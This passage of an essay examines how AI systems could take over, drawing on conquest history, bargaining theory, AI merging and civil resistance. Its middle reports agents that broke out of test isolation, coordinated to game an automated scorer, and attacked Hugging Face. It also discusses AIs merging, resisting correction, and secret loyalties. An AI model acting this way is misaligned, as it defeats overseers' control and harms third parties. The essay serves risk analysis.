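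The contracts fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. In 14 seconds near the end, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their net holdings by only about 200. Some shares briefly sold for a cent, and others for 100,000 dollars. Most prices recovered within half an hour, but the regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and people still argue about it. In 2016 a London trader admitted placing large false orders that day.

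An automatic rule stopped the fall. The exchange's computers detected that prices were about to move too far and paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. That is too short for a person to study anything, but it broke the cycle of machines reacting to each other and gave other buyers' orders time to arrive. Regulators later added automatic pauses for individual shares and revised the longer market-wide halts, which stopped trading for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020.

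A slow overseer can therefore control a fast system by deciding in advance when it must stop. Knight Capital had no working limit of this kind when its software malfunctioned in 2012. But trading halts work because every order for a contract has to pass through the exchange's computers, and because traders accepted the exchange's rules when they joined. An AI system running on stolen or rented chips would not have to send its actions through a comparable checkpoint unless the owners of data centers and networks had built such checks into them beforehand.

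### Three conquests in thirty years

In the 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts the course of AI, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests to argue against a simple model of AI takeover. In that model, an AI system starts in a laboratory with almost no resources, so it would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo gave three counterexamples: Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513; Cortés, who invaded Mexico in 1519; and Francisco Pizarro, who moved against the Inca empire from about 1530.

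The invaders had better weapons than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly better. Kokotajlo points out that their guns took about two minutes to reload, so they fought mostly with swords, and that many Spaniards in Mexico swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He describes a takeover as largely diplomatic. A conqueror persuades people that he is the one to obey, defeats one rival at a time, and uses the allies he gains from each victory in the next fight.

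Cortés landed with about 500 soldiers. He fought the city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, then allied with it. In November 1519 he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and soon took its ruler Moctezuma prisoner. The following June the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. Cortés came back with a much larger native army and besieged the city, which fell in August 1521. Pizarro moved faster still. In November 1532 he invited the Inca emperor Atahualpa to a meeting and, with 168 men, captured him the same day.

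Calling Cortés's force small is misleading, because native allies made up 98 percent of his army by Kokotajlo's own estimate. People in the discussion after his talk added that the peoples of Mexico did not fight as one side. Many were hostile to each other and looked for allies against the strongest local power. The Spaniards also left native rulers and tribute systems in place for years afterwards.

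Gardiner's student history paper *The Aztec Empire*, based mainly on an account by Aztec scholars and a Franciscan friar, explains why so many changed sides. The Aztecs governed most of their provinces loosely, through local rulers, and relied on the belief that nobody could defeat them. Spanish weapons and disease destroyed that belief. The capital was also easy to starve once its neighbors defected. Its 150,000 to 200,000 people lived on islands in a salty lake and brought in much of their food and all their drinking water.

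Disease is the more serious objection, because the conquistadors brought it unintentionally and AI systems would have no equivalent unless someone made one. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520, after the Spaniards had fled, and killed Moctezuma's successor. An Inca emperor died a few years before Pizarro arrived, most likely from an epidemic that was probably also smallpox, and his sons fought a civil war over the throne.

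Defenders of the comparison answer that Afonso had no help from disease, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases for centuries. But he took ports and fortresses, not large inland empires. Defenders also argue that even if disease had killed nine people in ten, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the invaders. However, a society that loses so many people may be unable to raise an army, even if many survive. The figure of nine in ten is also misleading here, because it covers about a century of epidemics, and far fewer people had died by 1521. Disease probably mattered most by killing rulers and breaking alliances at the worst moment.

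The conquests are good evidence that a small group with moderate advantages can take over a divided society during a crisis, but not that it could take over a united one. Kokotajlo also acknowledges that perhaps a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

### The Mapuche had time to learn

The Mapuche of southern Chile met the same invaders and kept their independence for more than three centuries. Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro, founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into Mapuche land around 1550. His men captured a boy named Lautaro, who worked as Valdivia's groom for several years. Lautaro learned to ride, saw that the horses and their riders got tired, and escaped. In December 1553 he led an attack at Tucapel, sending in fresh groups of warriors in turn until the Spanish horses were exhausted. The Mapuche killed Valdivia and his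 whole party.

Lautaro died in battle in 1557, but the Mapuche kept adapting. They fought with long pikes, bred their own horses, and had a strong cavalry by the end of the century. In 1598 they killed another Spanish governor, and over the next six years they destroyed or emptied the Spanish towns south of the Biobío river. Spain recognized the river as a frontier in 1641. The Mapuche stayed independent until a Chilean army with modern rifles, railways and the telegraph conquered them between the 1860s and the 1880s.

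The Mapuche had other advantages, which gave them the years they needed to learn. They had no emperor for an invader to kidnap and no capital to besiege, and their land offered much less silver than Peru or Mexico, so Spain had less reason to pay for a long war. Epidemics killed many of them too, but they had no central government to collapse.

### When a defender can still learn

People infer from the conquistadors that a moderately superior AI system could take over before its opponents worked out how to respond. In the sixteenth century, however, both sides thought at the same speed. The Spaniards were ahead because they had better weapons and experience of conquest. Pizarro could copy Cortés's kidnapping of a ruler, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of it. Such a lead shrinks as the other side gains experience.

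Even the defeated empires learned as they fought. During the siege of Tenochtitlan, Aztec canoe crews zigzagged to avoid cannon fire, and others drove hidden stakes into the lake bed to trap Spanish ships. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom Pizarro had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled. His commanders destroyed several columns of Spanish troops by trapping them in mountain gorges, and Manco rode a captured horse into battle. He and his sons held out in a remote region until 1572. But by the time these defenders had learned how to fight the Spaniards, they had lost most of their allies or their capital, whereas the Mapuche still had their land and people.

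A faster side can deny its opponent the chance to learn in two ways. It can strike the decisive blow before the opponent has learned how to defend itself, as Pizarro did with his ambush. It can also change its methods so quickly that what the opponent learns is soon out of date. Lautaro's years as a groom were useful because the Spaniards still fought on horseback in much the same way when he attacked them. An opponent that could invent and test a new method every week would have abandoned those tactics long before he escaped.

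The size of either effect depends on how much of the campaign consists of thinking. Suppose an AI system thinks 50 times faster than people and wants to repeat a conquest that took two years. If thinking made up 90 percent of that time, the system would finish in about 12 weeks. If thinking made up only 10 percent, and marching, shipping and building the rest, it would need more than 21 months. Breaking into a computer network is close to the first case, and human defenders might see only the result. Seizing territory is close to the second. Alliances also take time. An AI system could negotiate with hundreds of leaders at once, using a separate instance for each, but it would still have to wait for each leader to decide.

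These delays help a defender who can see what is happening and interfere. Cortés needed 13 small ships to control the lake around Tenochtitlan, and building them took months. He had the parts made in Tlaxcala, beyond the Aztecs' reach, and porters carried them over the mountains. The Aztecs gained little from the delay because they could not stop the work. An AI system that needed a factory might similarly order the parts through ordinary companies, which would have no reason to suspect danger.

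The opponents of a fast AI system may also have fast AI systems, whereas the Aztecs and the Mapuche had no equivalent. If both sides can plan and adapt at a similar rate, a defender who survives the first attack can again learn from it. People would then depend on their machines to notice the attack and choose a response, as the exchange depended on its computers in 2010. Political decisions would lag furthest behind, since a legislature can take years to act, as Parliament did with the East India Company. Physical steps such as delivering chips or opening a factory leave more time for a person to refuse, provided nobody has removed the approval requirement to save time.

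## Merging: separate systems can become one

The conquistadors often fought each other. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, sent Cortés to explore and trade, and Cortés rejected his authority soon after landing. In 1520 Velázquez sent a larger force to arrest him, so Cortés had to leave Tenochtitlan at a critical moment to fight other Spaniards. In Peru, Pizarro and his partner Diego de Almagro fell out over Cusco. Pizarro's brother had Almagro executed in 1538, and Almagro's followers killed Pizarro three years later.

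People can hope for quarrels within a stronger opponent, but AI systems might have fewer of them if they can merge. "Merging" can mean several things. Engineers can average the weights of two models, train one model on another's answers, or send one update to every instance. In theory, two systems with different aims could also hand their power to a successor they build together.

### Averaging weights

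Engineers can merge two models of the same design by averaging their corresponding weights. If a weight is 0.8 in one model and 0.4 in the other, the merged model gets 0.6. The result is the same size as either original, and making it takes very little compute compared with training.

Averaging works best when both models started as copies of the same model. Suppose a company trains one copy further on medical questions and another on legal questions. This extra training usually changes the weights only slightly, so each weight still does much the same job in both copies, and the averaged model often keeps a good part of both skills. Developers routinely average models this way, though the results tend to get worse the longer the copies have trained separately.

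Averaging the weights of models from unrelated training runs rarely works well, even if the models behave identically. For example, suppose a network with two units computes the absolute value of a number. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, an input of 5 gives 5 + 0 = 5, and an input of −5 gives 0 + 5 = 5. A network with weights of −1 and 1 gives the same results, because it has the same two units in the opposite order. But averaging the two networks gives weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

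Separate training runs assign the same functions to different units in a large model, so averaging two separately trained models damages the result. Researchers have had some success matching up the units before averaging, mostly in small networks. Models from rival companies usually also differ in size and design, so they have no matching positions to average.

### Learning from another model's answers

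Distillation avoids this problem because it uses only a model's outputs. A developer gives one model, the teacher, many prompts and records its answers, then trains a second model, the student, to give the same answers. The student learns more from each example if the developer can also record the teacher's probabilities. For example, if the teacher gives 70 percent to one diagnosis of a rash, 25 percent to a second and almost nothing to the rest, the student learns that the two diseases look alike and which is more likely.

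Companies routinely use distillation to make small, cheap models from large ones, and a student can learn from several teachers with unrelated designs. Distillation takes much more compute than averaging because the student must be trained. The student also learns only what the prompts bring out, and it picks up many of the teacher's mistakes. If the prompts include no questions about tax law, for example, the student may gain little of the teacher's knowledge of the subject.

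### One update for every instance

An instance's weights don't change while it works, so whatever it learns about a customer's files stays in its context and disappears when the task ends, unless it saves notes for other instances to read. To add what instances learn to the model's weights, developers collect records of many instances' work, train the model further on the useful ones, test the new weights and load them onto all their machines. Every instance started after that has the lesson, whereas a hospital that finds a better treatment has to retrain its doctors one by one.

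Companies routinely replace their models' weights, but they usually do so in batches and train on only some of the records. Privacy rules can prevent them from using customers' work, and training on new material can weaken old skills. A bad update also reaches everyone who uses the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter its users.

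### A company that learns as one mind

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines how shared learning would change a company whose workers and managers were all AI systems as capable as people. He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and was only 25 percent sure that it roughly described how such companies would work.

Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself and learns about most of their work from filtered reports. Patel imagines copies of an AI Pichai replacing all 30,000 middle managers. A central system, "mega-Sundar", keeps sending out specialized copies and taking back what they learn. The copies could pass on their knowledge through written summaries, direct edits to the weights, or the internal numbers that a model computes before it produces words. Patel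 thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year to run the central system, because a single good decision might earn billions.

Such a company could also copy itself. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, and people can't be copied. An automated company could copy a small team that had worked well and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

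Patel expects the company to keep everything its copies learn, but this would take a great deal of compute. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as writing one, so if the central model were the same size as its copies, learning from everything they wrote would take about three times the compute they had used to write it. A million copies each writing 50 tokens a second would produce about 1,600 trillion tokens in a year, more than a hundred times the training text of a large model of the mid-2020s. The company would have to select and summarize what the copies wrote, and would lose some knowledge, though probably much less than a human company does. Patel himself suggests that putting messages into words may be useful because it forces a system to compress what it knows into an insight.

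Patel also says that employees in such a company would not pursue their own goals. Copies of one model would probably agree with each other more than people do, but they could all agree on something the owners don't want. Patel recognizes part of this problem, warning that shareholders would know roughly nothing about what their AI workers were doing. He expects the market to remain a check on the company, because one that grows too large may follow its internal plans until they no longer match what customers will pay for.

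### What people lose between them

Human organizations lose knowledge when people leave. In the 2000s the American government needed a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish old nuclear warheads, but no longer knew how to make it. The factory had kept few records, and almost everyone who had worked on the material had retired or left. When engineers reconstructed the process, the product was faulty. They later discovered that the material depended on an impurity in one of the original ingredients, which modern cleaning removed. A saved AI model would have preserved what the old staff knew, but not the role of the impurity, which they had never noticed.

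Employers also have trouble with people who pursue their own ends. Velázquez, in Cuba, could not watch Cortés, who could expect far more gold and honor from conquering Mexico for himself than from obeying orders. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and organizations spend heavily on audits, bonuses and supervisors to limit it. Allies are even harder to keep in line because no one supervises them. The thirteen American colonies struggled to get each other to pay for a common war, and coup plotters have to worry that an accomplice will inform on them.

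### Why rivals fight when a deal would suit both

Rivals often fail to keep the peace even when both would gain from it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value. Two states that could foresee how a war would end would do better to agree on that outcome in advance and avoid the destruction.

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 1. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers peace if it gets more than 0.5 of the territory, and B prefers peace if A gets less than 0.7, because B then keeps more than 0.3. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, they both prefer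 to give A any share x for which

p − c_A < x < p + c_B.

The range of settlements that both states prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting, so it exists whenever war is costly. This assumes that the states can divide the territory and do not enjoy gambling. Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide, but Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem in these cases is that the two sides cannot make binding promises.

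Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states fight anyway. One is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 60 percent, A will demand at least 70 percent of the territory and B at least 50 percent, and these add up to more than 100 percent. Russia made few concessions before the war of 1904 because its leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence and knew how well it had trained its army, but Russia had no reason to believe boasts, and proof might have given away Japan's plan.

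The other reason is that no authority can enforce the bargain. Suppose A's chance of victory will rise to 90 percent next year. War will then be worth 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so A will be able to take everything without a fight. A can promise today to settle for 0.6, but B has no reason to believe it and may prefer a war now that is worth 0.3. An advantage from striking first has a similar effect. If A's chance is 75 percent when it attacks and 45 percent when B does, A needs at least 0.65 to stay at peace, but B will attack unless A accepts 0.55 or less. Some bargains would still leave both sides better off than war, but under any of them at least one side would gain by attacking first. Fearon thinks that in practice the first-strike advantage mostly makes other causes of war worse. Very fast weapons or computer attacks could increase that advantage.

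### A successor that both sides build

Companies that want to cooperate can either trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which means supervising a larger staff indefinitely. In *trade or merge?*, computer scientist Wei Dai (2008) suggested that two AI systems might merge by building a third whose goal is a weighted average of theirs and giving it all their information and assets. They would have to check the new system only once, when they built it.

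In Fearon's example, A and B would hand their armies and the territory to a successor that gave A's aims about 60 percent of the benefit and B's about 40 percent. That A had been about to grow stronger would no longer matter, because A would have no army of its own with which to demand more, and neither side would be left to strike first.

People have tried something similar by uniting states. The Scottish Parliament voted itself out of existence in 1707, on terms that protected Scotland's church and laws. Scots held only 45 of the 558 seats in the new House of Commons. In 1712 the new Parliament restored landowners' right to choose church ministers, which many Scots regarded as a breach of the terms. Scots could read the treaty in 1707, but they had no way to check what a British Parliament would want five years later.

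Two AI systems merging into a single successor would each need to verify that it pursued the agreed mix of aims and would keep doing so as it learned. Each would also need to verify that the program both had inspected was the one running, and that the other had handed over everything. They could build the successor at a site they both monitored, transfer their assets in small steps so that cheating early gained little, and then shut themselves down. Copying makes the shutdown harder to verify, because a system could keep its old weights on a hidden disk. It would still need compute to run them, which is harder to hide.

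Choosing the weights for the average is also a problem. Suppose one system scores one point for each ton of steel used in telescopes, and the other scores three points for each ton used in bridges. A successor that weighted the two scores equally would earn 0.5 points per ton for telescopes and 1.5 for bridges, so it would build only bridges. The telescope system would refuse and demand a different formula, and there is no natural unit for comparing the scores. A joint successor therefore solves the problem of enforcing a bargain, but the two systems still have to agree on its terms.

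Dai pointed out that existing systems could instead modify themselves to share a common aim, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they did. Merging this way might stop when only two blocs were left, because there would be no third party to do the checking. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that a system that lets people shut it down or change its aims is a poor partner in a merger, since the other side cannot rely on the aims it agreed to. If merging is a large advantage, developers who keep their systems correctable might therefore lose out to those who don't.

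### Could AI systems trust each other?

Nobody has carried out a merger of this kind, and present models may be unsuited to it. Dai's proposal is simplest for systems that have a utility function, an explicit formula that scores every possible outcome. Today's models have no such formula that anyone can extract and average. Whatever aims they have depend on billions of weights that researchers only partly understand. A skeptic in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by reading each other's brain scans. Supporters reply that developers may eventually build systems whose aims are easier to isolate, and that such systems would have an advantage because they could make deals that others could not.

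AI systems with different owners may also be unable to inspect each other, because companies hide their models' weights from competitors. But a company has strong reasons to inspect its own model, and any tool that let two AI systems verify each other's aims could also help the company verify them. AI systems might therefore become transparent to their overseers before they become transparent to each other. This is a good reason to doubt that rival systems will soon merge in secret, though it is weaker if AI systems much more capable than people invent verification methods that people can't follow.

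Even instances of one model don't necessarily have the same aims. If a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate, the two instances will try to get opposite results. The aims of instances that keep notes over long projects could diverge further, much as identical twins who work for different firms develop different loyalties.

### Seven hundred agents in one attack

AI agents can already cooperate well without merging, as events at OpenAI in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, based on several models, on cybersecurity problems. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent three people to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more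 than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible problems. They shared an interest in getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and the attack grew out of their efforts to learn how it worked. One agent became a coordinator and sent out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received work traceable to it. Some agents took part in experiments that risked failure on their own problem to get information for the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, found this preference for collective effort over individual goals one of the most striking parts of the report.

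The agents did all this by writing messages to each other, not by averaging their weights or building a joint successor. They had some of the same problems as a human organization, including duplicated work. Cooperating was also easier for them than it would be for rivals, because they worked for one company, wanted the same kind of result, and lost nothing when another agent succeeded. The incident is therefore strong evidence that separate instances can act together against their owner's wishes, but weak evidence that systems with conflicting aims could trust each other.

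The 700 agents were the great majority of those using the message board at the height of the attack. Many of the others may have finished or not yet started, so the difference between 1,200 and 700 doesn't mean that 500 agents refused. Wijk and colleagues did, however, find an agent that judged another's activity malicious and decided not to take part. The exact counts are uncertain because the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records. Mother Jones reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model doing much of this work had deceived them.

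### Counting on rivals to stay divided

People sometimes expect several powerful AI systems to keep each other in check, which would leave room for everyone else. Rival empires have sometimes left room for a small state in this way. In the 1890s Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Britain and France each preferred an independent Siam to one that the other controlled, and in 1896 they agreed to leave its central valley alone. Siam lost outlying territory to both but never became a colony.

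Siam's independence was useful to the two empires because neither wanted to border on a rival it didn't trust. If two AI systems merged into a successor that both had verified, it would have no rival to keep at a distance and so wouldn't need a buffer. Merging of this kind is still only theoretical, so for now it is just a possible way for the comparison to fail.

The comparison was weak even before AI. Prussia had recently fought a long war against Austria and Russia when the three agreed to take parts of Poland in 1772. After two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, no Polish state remained. The three powers did not need to merge or even trust each other much, because each could hold its share with its own army. The Spanish conquerors of Peru fought among themselves, but mostly over land they had already taken, so their infighting did not save the Incas. Manco Inca sheltered some of Almagro's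 defeated followers, and they murdered him in about 1544.

Divisions among AI systems would therefore protect people only if at least one powerful system, or its owner, gained from their independence. Owners and governments can help keep systems apart by training them separately and controlling how they communicate, but these measures can fail, as OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents did.

In a gentler comparison, quoted in Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, the economist Robin Hanson likens life among far more capable machines to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees don't need the residents to share their values as long as the residents obey the law, which the residents need to keep the peace among themselves. Dai answers that AI systems able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and so would not have that reason to keep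 the laws that protect people. Hanson's argument still holds if merging stays difficult and AI systems go on relying on contracts and courts, but only if the law also covers people. Residents protect retirees partly because they expect to be old themselves, and an AI system might have a similar interest only if it expected newer models to replace it.

Merging makes other historical warnings stronger. Cortés turned other cities against the Aztecs even while his own side was sending soldiers to arrest him. A group of AI systems with a common aim could make separate offers to rival governments without such internal conflict, and the governments would still have no way to bind each other to refuse.

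## Human labor: rulers have always needed people

People who face a united opponent can still refuse to work for it. The French writer Étienne de La Boétie made this argument around 1550 in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. He wrote that one man can oppress a million only with the eyes, hands and feet that they lend him, so he falls if they stop serving, even if nobody fights him. They rarely stop, he explained, because many of them benefit from his rule. Five or six people profit from being close to the tyrant, six hundred profit under them and six thousand under those, until a large part of the country would lose something if he fell.

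In 1741 the philosopher David Hume pointed out that force is always on the side of the governed, so governments have only opinion to support them. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his Mamluk soldiers like men, by their opinion.

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a practical theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's power comes from things people supply, such as labor, technical skill and the obedience of the police, and that people can withdraw them through strikes, boycotts or deliberately slow work. *Change Agent*, an essay hostile to Sharp, objects that he developed the theory at Harvard with Department of Defense money and urged American and NATO leaders to use it against the Soviet Union, but the theory's origin has no bearing on whether it is true.

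Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, pointed out that refusing to work hurts a ruler who wants people's labor, but not one who wants their land and would be glad to see them leave. British settlers in Australia often had no use for the labor of the people they drove off the land, so a strike would have achieved nothing. Galtung concluded that people whose labor isn't needed must find allies among those the ruler does depend on. Automation could make almost everyone's labor unnecessary to rulers.

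### The people a ruler cannot lose

No ruler needs everyone's help. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues use the term "winning coalition" for the supporters a leader can't do without. The coalition's size affects how the leader spends money. A dictator with a billion dollars who needs 1,000 officers and officials can give each of them a million. A prime minister with the same sum who needs 10 million voters could give each only 100 dollars, and will please them more by building roads and hospitals that everybody can use.

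Dictators have more reason to fear their supporters than the public. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

Fear of insiders also makes dictatorships less competent. Fisher (2025) points out in *Liberty by Design* that a tyrant needs loyalty above all, but the most capable people often refuse to give it, so he has to recruit less capable ones. A ruler served by obedient AI systems would not have to choose between loyalty and ability.

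### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch in Germany is the standard example of a coup that failed for lack of cooperation. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to cut its army to 100,000 men, and in February 1920 the defense minister ordered two powerful volunteer units to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz refused to give them up. On 13 March one of the units, a naval brigade of 5,000 to 6,000 men, marched into Berlin on his orders, and Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, declared himself chancellor.

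The government had asked its generals for protection, but nearly all of them refused to fire on fellow soldiers. Most of the ministers fled, and the Social Democrats among them called a general strike, which up to 12 million workers joined. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity, the newspapers stopped, and army units in the city could communicate only by courier. When Kapp asked the central bank for ten million marks, it required an authorized signature, which senior ministry officials refused to give. Kapp threatened strikers with death, to no effect, and gave up on 17 March.

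The historian Erich Eyck, quoted in *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)*, credited the coup's failure mainly to the strike and to "the refusal of the higher civil servants to collaborate". Another history, civilresistance.info's *Satyagraha to People Power*, exaggerates when it describes total non-cooperation at every level of society. Several regional commanders accepted the new government, officials in the eastern provinces obeyed it, and many senior civil servants elsewhere waited to see who would win. Lüttwitz's own commanders also abandoned him while the conservative parties were negotiating his departure. The coup failed because enough people refused to cooperate in posts that Kapp could not fill, including those at power stations, printing works and the bank.

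Refusal had also helped the coup begin. Soldiers disobeyed a lawful government by refusing to shoot at the rebels, so disobedience helped both sides within one week.

### Moscow, August 1991

Strikes mattered much less in the Soviet coup of August 1991. On 18 August a group of senior officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea, two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more power. The group included the vice president, the defense minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They declared a state of emergency the next morning and sent hundreds of tanks into Moscow.

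They did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest republic. He reached the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. Few workers outside some coal mines responded, but tens of thousands of people surrounded the building to protect it.

The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, looked over the site and concluded that an attack would kill hundreds of civilians. Alpha had taken part in an assault in Lithuania that January, and political leaders had then denied ordering it. Its officers did not want to take the blame again. They did not attack, and army commanders who were supposed to support them stalled. Three young men died that night in a clash with an armored column. In the morning the defense minister ordered the troops out of the city.

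Most accounts of these refusals come from the officers themselves, who later had good reason to say they had refused. The plotters also made the mistake of leaving Yeltsin free. According to a note in civilresistance.info's *Civil Resistance to Military Coups*, David Remnick's history of the period emphasizes both popular support for the resistance and the plotters' mistakes. But the plotters had enough tanks to take the building and lacked men willing to use them.

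A determined government can survive many refusals if it can find enough soldiers who still obey. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best army groups, refused to lead it against protesters in Beijing. The government replaced him, and in June his former troops joined others in clearing the city, killing at least several hundred people.

### How often refusal works

Sharp and Jenkins, in *The Anti-Coup*, include Germany in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1991 among their main examples of defeated coups. Examples chosen for their success can't show how often refusal works. To investigate how often it does, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They classed each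 one as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result.

By this measure, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that more people can join a nonviolent campaign. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one. A crowd that size includes relatives and neighbors of soldiers and officials, which makes those soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

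Critics have questioned how well the data separate nonviolent campaigns from violent ones. Many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots, and the sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots and other unarmed violence often accompanied moves toward democracy. The data may also leave out peaceful movements that the police crushed before they grew large enough to count, which would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with about 8 percent of violent ones.

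Even the higher figure comes from a century when every government needed human police and workers. If crowds win mainly by persuading the people a government relies on, their chances depend on how many such people remain.

### How much a strike can stop

Suppose that an economy uses H units of human labor and A units of AI labor, and that either can replace the other in any task. Total labor is H + A, so a strike by everyone removes the share

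H ÷ (H + A).

Without AI, the strike removes everything. If H is 100 and A is 9,900, it removes 1 percent, which a government might not notice.

Economists call such labor perfect substitutes, but real workers and machines seldom are. The elasticity of substitution is infinite for perfect substitutes and zero for inputs that must be used in a fixed ratio. At an elasticity of 2, replacement is still fairly easy, and output is proportional to (√H + √A)² if both kinds of labor have equal weight. The table shows how much output would be lost if all 100 units of human labor went on strike.

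| AI labor | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 2 | One essential task needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 900 | 10% | 44% | 100% |
| 9,900 | 1% | 17% | 100% |

The last column describes a bottleneck. If AI systems run every office, farm and factory but only people can repair the power grid, a strike by the repair crews eventually stops the offices, farms and factories too. Demirer and colleagues' estimate for programming, an elasticity of 0.25, is closest to this column. In formulas of this type, if the elasticity is below 1, output falls to zero without people, however much AI labor there is. But their estimate describes ordinary changes in how programmers work, and a government facing a total strike would look much harder for replacements.

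As automation spreads, each person who still does an essential task can stop more of the economy, but a government has fewer of these people to control. Kapp could not jail 12 million strikers, but a government that needed only 5,000 grid engineers could pay them lavishly, house them under guard and train replacements in secret.

A government can also prepare for a strike by building up stocks. When British coal miners went on strike in March 1984, coal still generated most of the country's electricity. But the government had stockpiled coal at the power stations, and about a quarter of the miners kept working. Power stations kept supplying electricity, and the union gave up after a year. A ruler with a large stock of AI chips could outlast a strike by chip makers in the same way, but cutting the electricity to the data centers would stop the AI systems within hours or days.

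### What AI still needs people for

Present AI systems are far from the bottom row of the table. People still have to help with much of the work that AI does best. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention.

The hardware depends on people even more. In a modern chip factory, machines carry the silicon from one step to the next, but engineers install, adjust and repair those machines. In 2023 the chipmaker TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona by about a year because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan.

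Data centers need constant repair too. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled most interruptions by restarting the job without the faulty machine, but people still had to replace the broken parts. A data center that nobody repaired would lose capacity month by month.

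Robots might eventually do this work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But at the current cost, a robot that takes three times as long as a person to replace a cooling pump costs $54 for each hour of human work it saves, and a robot that can't remove the pump saves no work, however little it costs. Forethought expects robots to need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

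### A ruler who no longer needs supporters

A ruler could stop needing other people's willing cooperation long before AI systems can do without human labor. Slaveholders and prison camps used armed guards to force work from people who hated them. Such a ruler needs willing guards but can force everyone else. If AI systems and robots replaced the guards, the miners and engineers could still be human but have little chance of refusing. Forced skilled work is hard to check, because an engineer can work slowly or sabotage a machine, but AI supervisors might catch more of this than human ones do.

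The order in which AI takes over jobs therefore matters. If it replaces office workers while armies remain human, a would-be dictator still has to persuade soldiers. If it replaces soldiers and police first, people lose that protection even while most of the economy still runs on their labor.

Forethought's 2025 study of coups is mainly about the loss of this protection. It identifies three risk factors:

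- **Singular loyalty:** institutions might replace staff with AI systems that obey one leader rather than the law or the institution.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone might build AI systems that appear to serve an institution while serving that person.
- **Exclusive access:** a few people might control far better AI than anyone else has, for planning, persuasion, hacking or weapons research.

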